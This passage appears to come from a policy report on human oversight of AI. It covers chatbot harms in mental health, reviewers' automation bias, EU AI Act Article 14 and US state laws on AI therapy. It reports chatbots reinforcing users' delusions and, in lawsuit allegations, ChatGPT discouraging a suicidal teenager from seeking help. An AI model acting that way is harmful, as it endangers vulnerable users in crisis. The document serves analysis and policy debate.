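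The review by Diel and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, shows how far research is from answering this. It covers 119 papers and lists 22 kinds of harm, but the list comes entirely from 32 papers of theory and commentary. Thirteen of these mention data privacy, 12 mention false information, and nine mention suicide, psychosis or other severe cases. These counts don't measure how often the harms happen, and the reviewers conclude that their frequency and impact remain unclear.

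Another 29 papers are empirical studies of chatbots used for mental health support. Eighteen test replies to written scenarios or simulated users, and only two examine conversations between patients and chatbots. Diel and colleagues found no research on whether inappropriate replies worsen mental health. They also left out papers on benefits, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

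Reports of individual cases can show that a problem may exist, but many come from journalists. Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed psychiatric harms reported in the media and concluded that formal safety monitoring is needed to determine whether they reflect real clinical risk. Reiter (2026), in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, identifies incident reports, clinical trials and health providers' records as possible sources of better data.

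Health records are useful evidence because clinicians don't write them to support a theory about chatbots. Søren Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. The search would have missed any patient whose clinician never asked about chatbots or didn't record the answer. It also shares the main weakness of case reports, because a note that a patient's delusions grew while he was using ChatGPT doesn't show whether they would have grown without it.

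An experiment that gave people in crisis a worse chatbot would be unethical. But a company could introduce a new safeguard to a random half of its users first, then compare how the two halves fared. Such a trial would show whether the safeguard prevents harm, which is close to what an overseer needs to know.

An overseer can notice signs of a crisis without knowing its cause, but the right response depends on the cause. If a woman starts talking to a chatbot all night because she is becoming ill, her conversations can alert an overseer even if they do her no harm. Cutting off her access makes sense if the chatbot is making her worse. If her conversations only reflect her illness, she needs treatment, and cutting her off could remove the one place where she talks about it.

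### Delusions and "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is a label from the press and case reports, not a diagnosis. It usually refers to people who develop delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them), or whose delusions deepen, while talking to a chatbot. The label suggests that AI is the cause, but it covers several possibilities. The person may already be ill and build the chatbot into an existing delusion, for instance by believing that it sends them secret messages. The chatbot may worsen an illness that has already begun, or trigger one in someone who was vulnerable. The strongest claim is that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

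Researchers have proposed ways a chatbot could worsen delusions. In one, a user mentions a strange idea and the chatbot agrees. The user then states the idea more confidently, and the chatbot adapts to the new version because it draws on what the user has already written. Diel and colleagues call this mutual amplification of beliefs. A chatbot that is available all night could also reduce the user's sleep and contact with other people, and both effects may raise the risk of psychosis.

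The evidence for this is thin. Of the seven papers on AI psychosis in the review, six are conceptual and one tests chatbots' replies to simulated users. Transluce's results make the loop more plausible because they confirm that older models often reinforced delusions, but they cannot show that the loop makes people ill, because the users were simulated.

Timing is especially hard to interpret here. People in a first episode of psychosis often search the internet early on about their unusual experiences, and they can now ask a chatbot instead. Mania makes people sleepless and talkative, so a man who sends a chatbot hundreds of messages one night and announces a cosmic discovery the next morning may already have been manic when he started.

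An existing illness does not rule out harm, however. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His diagnosis makes it harder to know how he would have fared without the chatbot. But if his account of the replies is accurate, his illness made them dangerous.

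### People whom a chatbot led towards help

A chatbot may also help someone through a crisis. In December 2025, *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reported on 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot, most often ChatGPT, during a mental health crisis. Many had been through a painful event such as a bereavement or a partner's infidelity, and four were actively suicidal. About a third said they had no access to a professional or a friend at the time. A third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to be a burden.

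Afterwards, 60% took a step that crisis research supports: 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. Another 16% went to sleep. One person described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that calmed them until they could ring their regular therapist in the morning.

These results need the same caution as the reports of harm. There was no comparison group, and some respondents, such as the one with a regular therapist, might have sought help anyway. The researchers recruited people through a mental health charity and asked each to recall one memorable conversation, which nearly 80% were satisfied with. The survey also misses anyone who died or was too ill to answer. It therefore shows that a chatbot can lead people towards human help, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

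None of the 53 called a helpline after the conversation, even when the chatbot repeatedly told them to. One became frustrated by the advice and went to bed. More than half had never tried a helpline. If a test scores a chatbot on whether it mentions a helpline, a reply can therefore pass without bringing anybody closer to help. The mental health professionals and advocates the researchers interviewed preferred smaller steps, such as asking the user to name someone who might be supportive, or practising what to say to that person.

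### Two lawsuits and what people could have noticed

Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations on Character.AI. She alleged that he had formed a romantic and sexualised relationship with one of its chatbot characters and told it about his suicidal thoughts, and that the company alerted nobody. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

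According to Garcia, people around her son noticed that something was wrong. He had become withdrawn, his grades had fallen and he had left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, but they did not know about his relationship with the chatbot.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025. They say he first used it for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody at the company stepped in.

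OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 response, it argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The first point is an argument from reverse causation, but earlier suicidal thoughts would not rule out that ChatGPT contributed, because a chatbot can worsen a crisis it did not start. If the reply about leaving a sign was as the Raines describe it, it is stronger evidence of causation than timing alone, because it discouraged a specific step towards help.

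Diel and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that courts had still not decided the lawsuits over suicides. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the private suits against OpenAI are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight other states sued in October. Those eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they may be able to prove this without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

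The two families describe different gaps in oversight. Sewell Setzer's parents could see the changes in his life but not his conversations. OpenAI allegedly had warnings from Adam Raine's conversations that no person acted on. A provider that flags messages still needs someone to read them in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team that could not keep up.

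Therapists and attentive relatives do not always know that someone is suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first blamed her job search. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, best friend or therapist.

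## Whether a human reviewer catches the system's errors

The fourth premise of the argument for oversight is that an overseer can notice over-reliance in time. When people use AI for decisions, this mostly depends on whether a human reviewer catches the system's errors. But the reviewer may accept them as readily as the user did.

### The circularity objection

Critics can argue that human oversight is circular. People propose it because users accept AI outputs too easily, but the overseer is also a human looking at AI outputs. If people in general tend to over-rely on AI, the overseer probably will too, and oversight then depends on an ability that users were found to lack.

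The objection is strongest when users review their own AI's advice. If the hospital responds to the missed bleed by naming the night-shift radiologist the tool's official overseer, the same tired person will be looking at the same marks on the screen, and the bleed will be no easier to see.

Over-reliance is a weaker objection to human review when a second person does the reviewing, because people who tend to over-rely on a system still catch some of its errors. Suppose one radiologist accepts 40 of every 100 wrong outputs, and a colleague who reads the scans afterwards accepts wrong outputs at the same rate. If their lapses are unrelated, the colleague catches 24 of the 40 errors that the first radiologist missed, and 16 remain. If the colleague simply signs whatever the first radiologist has signed, all 40 remain.

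Having a second reviewer matters less than having one who judges independently. A colleague who is rested, has enough time and reads the scan before seeing the AI's marks is fairly independent. But if the colleague opens a report that both the AI and another doctor have endorsed, they have even more reason to agree than the first reader had. No reviewer is completely independent, because a very faint bleed is hard for everyone to see.

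Gaube and colleagues build some of this separation into their framework. In their example of AI for head scans, the radiologist who uses the tool is in a "task layer", and the senior radiologist who audits decisions is in an "oversight layer" above it. But they also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as a real-time overseer, so their framework still allows the arrangement most open to the objection.

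### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes human oversight compulsory for some systems. It distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The oversight rules are in Article 14, which has five paragraphs. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the following:

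1. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements.
3. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
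4. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:
   - (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
   - (b) remain aware of automation bias;
   - (c) interpret its output correctly;
   - (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
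   - (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.
5. For remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both need the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14(4)(b) is the only part of the article that mentions over-reliance. It refers to "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a decision that a person will make.

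Remote biometric identification means recognising people by comparing features such as their faces or voices with a database. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance includes the example of a system that finds public figures in media archives. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the check where mistakes do the most harm.

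Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and emergency calls, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The second is to be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. These include the medical device law, so the radiologist's tool would probably be high-risk.

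Annex III does not list companion chatbots. It includes emotion recognition systems, but under biometrics, which concerns data such as faces and voices, not typed messages. Article 14 would therefore not require a human overseer for the lonely man's chatbot just because he relies on it for comfort.

The requirements do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

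The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to name these products. If a private hospital installs the radiologist's tool before August 2028 and its design changes little afterward, Article 14 may never apply to the tool.

### Awareness is not enough

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what the clause on over-reliance would achieve. As far as they know, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that the clause calls for awareness without adequately addressing the design and context that cause the bias.

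Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention. Its likely causes include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, screen layout, the user's training and whether the user is accountable for the result. A radiologist who understands automation bias may still miss a bleed because 40 other scans are waiting.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for automation bias in a way that doesn't match its causes. Only the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, has an explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias. A hospital that deploys the system controls staffing, the time available for each scan and most of the training. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the awareness duty wherever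 they control the causes. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy.

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act arguably already deals with design, since it requires interfaces that make oversight effective. Laux and Ruschemeier use this requirement to argue for a stricter reading, in which providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. They accept that the Act's weak wording may reflect uncertainty about what causes the bias and what reduces it. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research instead of setting a fixed list of measures. In the final version of their paper, they add that the standards should hold both providers and deployers accountable.

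Even a stricter duty would be hard to enforce. A single missed bleed could result from automation bias or from a difficult scan, so proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. For example, an expert witness might find from the time stamps that a radiologist approved report after report within seconds.

People do not always agree on what counts as an error. Suppose a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is below a common fairness threshold of 80%. But an overseer could reasonably decide that such small numbers do not show unfairness, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold.

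Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of overcorrection. Because Article 14 mentions only the tendency to trust AI too much, providers have an incentive to make overseers suspicious, and suspicious overseers may reject many correct outputs.

### When overrides help

A simple calculation shows how costly overcorrection can be. It uses figures from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, which imagines an AI that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. Suppose they judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, and their errors are independent:

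| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI disagree in 260 cases, of which the doctor is right in 80 and the AI in 180. In the 20 cases where both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer because there are only two possible answers, so nothing alerts the doctor to a problem.

An overseer can improve on the AI only by overriding it in some of the 80 cases. Each time the overseer overrides it in one of the 180, a correct output is spoiled. The number of correct final answers is therefore:

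900 + (80 × share of the 80 caught) − (180 × share of the 180 spoiled)

Overrides help only if the share caught is more than 180/80, or 2.25, times the share spoiled. The results vary widely between overseers:

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Always overrides it | 80 | 180 | 80.0% |
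| Overrides half the time, at random | 40 | 90 | 85.0% |
| Catches half the errors and spoils a tenth of the correct outputs | 40 | 18 | 92.2% |
| Overrides only when the AI is wrong | 80 | 0 | 98.0% |

A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still be a useful overseer, but only if they can recognise when to overrule it. Being right 80% of the time is not enough without that ability.

Human reviewers find it harder to improve on an AI's accuracy as the AI gets better. Suppose a doctor who is right in 80% of cases reviews 1,000 decisions by an AI that is right in 95%, and their errors are independent. The doctor alone is right in 40 cases, and the AI alone is right in 190. To avoid lowering overall accuracy, the doctor must correct the AI in a share of the 40 cases at least 4.75 times as large as the share of the 190 in which they wrongly overrule it. Deskilling has a similar effect,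 because it reduces the number of AI errors that the doctor could catch.

The required ratio also rises when the AI and the doctor tend to be wrong in the same cases. If both are wrong in 60 of the original cases instead of 20, the doctor can catch at most 40 errors, and the ratio rises to 3.5.

Some errors do more harm than others, so accuracy is not the only consideration. Missing a bleed, for example, may be worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. If each error the doctor catches would have done three times as much harm as each error an override creates, the share of errors caught needs to be only 0.75 times the share of correct answers spoiled for the harms to balance. A cautious overseer could therefore lower accuracy and still reduce harm.

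In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians overrode 65% of the AI's errors but also 36% of its correct outputs. They were therefore 1.8 times as likely to override an error as a correct output, but that ratio needed to be almost 3.6 for their judgment to improve on the AI's answers.

### Trials of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found much the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

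These results concern systems that are now several generations old. Comparing the human-AI combination with the stronger partner alone is also a demanding test, because the combination can do better than the weaker partner and still fail it. But when the AI is the stronger partner, this is the right test for an overseer, whose job is to improve on what the AI would do alone.

Trials with more capable models have found that AI helps doctors, but have not shown that doctors using AI outperform the AI alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

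One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the model well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. The doctor and the AI each analysed a written case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each suggested diagnosis and invited discussion. The researchers randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own.

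Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75% on average. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median). The differences between the AI alone and the doctors who used it were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the doctors made the AI's answers worse, and it gives no sign that they improved them.

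The doctors who answered first could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. So the AI was a useful check on the doctors, but it sometimes led them to a worse answer.

According to epocrates, a medical information service, Emanuel and colleagues wrote in *JAMA* in August 2026 that they think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, or physicians in control of an AI, at five basic cognitive tasks. If they are right, a reviewer who relies on ordinary clinical judgment will introduce more errors than they correct. A reviewer could still be worth having to catch rare, severe failures, which have little effect on an average score.

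AI agents carry out tasks of many steps on their own, which gives reviewers more to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a set of three user studies from 2026, found that people missed small but important errors when they read the usual log of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. A hospital that judged such a display by its staff's opinions would probably overestimate how much it improved their decisions.

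Reviewers do better when they can easily check an answer against a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cited its evidence to people checking court files in cases where one side had not responded. With it, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked over 25% faster. They made 62% fewer errors when checking one of the debt balances.

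This study tested AI as an aid to people reviewing legal paperwork, not people's oversight of AI. But it may explain why citations helped here and sometimes misled the dermatologists. A reviewer can check whether an address in a court file matches, while a medical passage can be relevant without settling the diagnosis.

Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Everett and colleagues used written cases instead of patients, and say their findings suggest hypotheses to test in clinics.

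### False assurance

If reviewers often fail to improve on an AI system, requiring them may do harm by making the system look safer than it is. The policy researcher Ben Green made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
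2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore give false assurance. They make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

Research on risk scores, which predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will reoffend, supports the second step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which such a score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because people stayed close to the score they had seen.

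In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved. A doctor's approval can make patients trust a diagnosis more without making it more accurate. Patients may also wrongly assume that the doctor can explain the AI's reasoning or change its decision.

Overseers sometimes catch errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which In-Mind cites as a promising example, examines staff who used a risk score to help screen calls about possible child neglect. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases. They had information about the families besides the score, which people in many experiments lack.

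Human oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. A person affected by a decision may want someone to hear their objection, explain the result or take responsibility for it. This is a good reason to involve a human reviewer, but only one with the knowledge and authority to do these things, and it does not show that the reviewer will catch errors.

Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan. This answers the objection about false assurance better than a general requirement for human oversight does, since a hospital would have to test its radiologists with the tool before relying on them to correct it.

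### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even when the operator had little control over what went wrong. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

An AI tool could miss a bleed on a scan during a night shift when the hospital's pace leaves the radiologist no time to look properly. The radiologist's signature would still be on the report, and the hospital could later say that a qualified human reviewed every scan.

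Responsibility might make reviewers more careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 physicians in China. Each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise the diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to different statements about how physicians and AI developers shared responsibility.

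Physicians with full responsibility got 59.6% of the diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in a control group. With only 24 physicians in each group, the true difference could be as large as nine or ten percentage points in either direction. Since nobody in the experiment faced a lawsuit, the statement of responsibility may also have had less effect than real liability would. Still, the result does not support the idea that holding the reviewer fully responsible improves the review.

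Dividing responsibility equally between physicians and developers did not help either. Accuracy in that group fell to 49.6%, though the fall could be due to chance, and confidence predicted significantly less well whether a diagnosis was correct. Liu and Wu explain such effects by suggesting that people may check less carefully when they share responsibility.

The AI Act avoids part of Elish's problem because it places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. A regulator could fine a company for a system that nobody can oversee effectively. But this does not stop an employer from disciplining the radiologist, or a patient from suing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends ensuring that overseers know they may override the system and do not harm their careers by doing so when managers measure how many cases they complete.

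### Remedies and their measured effects

Reviewers might do better under different conditions, but the evidence for the usual proposals to help them is uneven. Few trials measure both how many errors reviewers catch with this help and how many correct outputs they wrongly change.

In a direct comparison, Everett and colleagues' trial found no benefit from having doctors answer before they saw the AI's analysis, an order that should keep the AI's answer from shaping their first impression. Total scores were 3 percentage points higher among doctors who saw the analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. Those doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

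But the order affected the AI as well as the doctors. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Doctors who answered first may therefore have received a less useful second opinion. The AI was also usually right, which favours seeing its answer early. Answering first should help mainly when the AI is wrong, but the overall scores combine those cases with the ones where it was right.

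A system can make people wait or give their own answer before it shows its advice. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes such measures as deliberate friction that encourages more critical thinking. It cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which found that these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people liked the most effective designs least. Yang and Ma object that a pause helps only if people recognise when a question is beyond their expertise.

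Liu and Wu found that physicians who saw prompts about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% of the diagnoses right, 12.5 points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The rise in accuracy alone does not show whether the prompts helped physicians reject wrong advice, accept correct advice or both. The prompts also cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because they appear only when the two disagree.

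An organisation can plant outputs it knows are wrong and record how many the reviewer catches. If it also records how often the reviewer rejects outputs known to be correct, it can estimate whether overrides help. There is little direct evidence that planted errors make people who review AI outputs more accurate, and too many could make reviewers suspicious of correct outputs. The organisation must also remove every planted error before it can affect a real patient.

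Payment and immediate feedback together made Shaw and Nave's participants about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer from the AI, but few workplaces can give feedback so quickly. A radiologist may learn of a missed bleed only if the patient returns, and may never learn that overriding the AI was unnecessary. Hospitals could partly solve this by having reviewers practise on old scans with confirmed diagnoses.

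*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Unlike a lecture on automation bias, this gives them practice at the task they will face. But training can also lead to overcorrection, so the cases should include correct outputs that look suspicious. Since the Digital Omnibus, the law has required providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

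A second reviewer can catch errors that the first missed, but also adds another chance to reject a correct output. Suppose two people check each match from a face-recognition system, and both must confirm it. Each confirms 20% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones. If they judge independently, together they confirm only 4% of false matches but reject almost 10% of true ones.

Having a second person check a face match helps less if the same lookalike fools both reviewers, or if one knows what the other decided. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the two checks to be separate, which helps with the second problem, but both reviewers still know that the system has reported a match.

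Bokov and colleagues note that a second expert's review can change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that it is not always possible to tell which opinion was more accurate. A hospital therefore cannot tell how many errors its second reader catches just by counting how often that reader disagrees with the first.

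## Licensed professionals as overseers of AI therapy

A hospital can check its radiologists against old scans with confirmed diagnoses. A therapist who oversees an AI system has no such answer key, and the conversation may take place at three in the morning, while the therapist is asleep. How much the therapist can notice and prevent depends on what the AI does:

- Drafting: the AI prepares notes or a treatment plan for the therapist and never talks to the patient. The therapist can reject a bad suggestion before it does any harm.
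- Monitored conversation: the AI talks to the patient, and a clinician reads the conversations or receives alerts about them. The clinician usually sees a bad reply only after the patient has read it. Grow Therapy's coach works this way.
- Unmonitored conversation: the AI talks to the patient and no clinician watches. Anyone who uses ChatGPT as a therapist is in this position.

Most of the US states that restrict AI therapy still allow drafting. They disagree much more about monitored conversation.

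### The Illinois Act

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) took effect on 1 August 2025. Under the Act, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.

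Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping therapy notes or finding referrals. They keep full responsibility for everything the AI produces. Before using AI for supplementary support in a recorded or transcribed session, they need the client's written consent, and a client who merely accepts general terms of use has not given it. They may not allow AI to:

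1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. engage in therapeutic communication with clients;
3. produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
4. detect emotions or mental states.

The Act allows AI to draft treatment plans but bans it from therapeutic communication with clients, even when a clinician closely monitors the conversation. The ban covers any exchange in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to address someone's mental health. The Act's examples include offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress.

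The ban on detecting mental states could make oversight harder. Software that warns a therapist about a client's suicidal messages arguably detects a mental state, even if the therapist decides how to respond. Grow Therapy's safety alerts depend on such software. The Act does not define what counts as detecting a mental state, so a cautious therapist in Illinois might do without these warnings.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm done and the circumstances. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support (help from people who have had similar problems), and public self-help or educational materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It does not exempt research or products that a federal regulator has cleared. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes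 physicians, so the four limits do not apply to psychiatrists, and the Act does not specify how the general ban applies to them.

A general chatbot not advertised as therapy probably falls outside the Act, although the phrase "improve an individual's mental health" is broad enough to leave some doubt. The lonely man's companion chatbot is probably outside it too, if its maker offers him company rather than treatment.

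IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) gives two main reasons for the Act, which both chambers passed unanimously. One is to protect patients from unqualified AI products, such as a therapy chatbot that reportedly recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. The other is to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, which may be a legitimate aim but is irrelevant to patient safety.

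### How other states differ

Four other states bar businesses from offering AI therapy without a professional, but the details vary. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans AI systems "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This wording covers chatbots built for therapy but probably not ChatGPT. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) exempts studies that an ethics board has approved. Maine's law has a similar exemption, according to the law firm Orrick.

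States differ most on whether an AI may talk to a professional's own patients. Nevada bars professionals from using AI to provide care directly, and Maine bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* allows such communication only while the professional, the AI and the client interact in real time, and reviewing the conversation afterwards does not satisfy the law. But the law exempts coaching, journaling and "therapeutic homework" tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders and that tell users they are no substitute for clinical care. An AI coaching tool for use between sessions might qualify.

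The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) resembles the Illinois Act but is more permissive. It lets AI communicate with a patient if a professional has agreed to treat that patient and the patient consents. The professional must exercise "reasonable therapeutic oversight" but is not responsible for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs.

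Rhode Island also requires professionals to monitor the safety of clients who use AI on their own initiative, and to intervene when necessary. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that the Act does not define adequate monitoring. A therapist cannot see a client's ChatGPT history and may not know that it exists.

Vermont's law is harder to interpret. It lets professionals use AI tools that comply with health privacy law if they review and approve "any mental health services". This could mean approving each reply before the patient sees it, which would allow AI to do little more than draft, or approving the service as a whole, which would allow monitored conversations between AI and patients.

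Nevada is the strictest about drafting. Professionals there may use AI only for administrative support and must check the accuracy of the records and notes it produces. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers tells members that they may still use AI to assist with therapy, assessment and diagnosis. The law's list of permitted tasks, which runs from scheduling to organising session notes, gives that reading little support.

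The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) instead permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

Utah law does not require clinicians to monitor users' conversations with a chatbot, but it gives companies an incentive to involve them in other ways. A company has a defence against some professional-licensing charges if it files a safety policy and follows it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, and how the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. It must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This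 standard is demanding because nobody has good figures for how often ordinary therapy does harm.

| State | AI drafts a treatment plan | AI talks to patients under a professional | Business offers AI therapy without a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Allowed after review and approval | Banned | Banned |
| Maine | Allowed after review and approval | Banned | Banned, with a research exception |
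| Nevada | Apparently banned | Banned | Banned if specifically programmed for it |
| Vermont | Allowed after review and approval | Unclear | Banned, with a research exception |
| Rhode Island | AI may not "determine" the plan | Allowed in an established treatment relationship | Banned, with exceptions for research and federally cleared tools |
| Colorado | Allowed after review and approval | Allowed only in real time | May not claim to provide psychotherapy |
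| Utah | Not covered | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed with disclosure |

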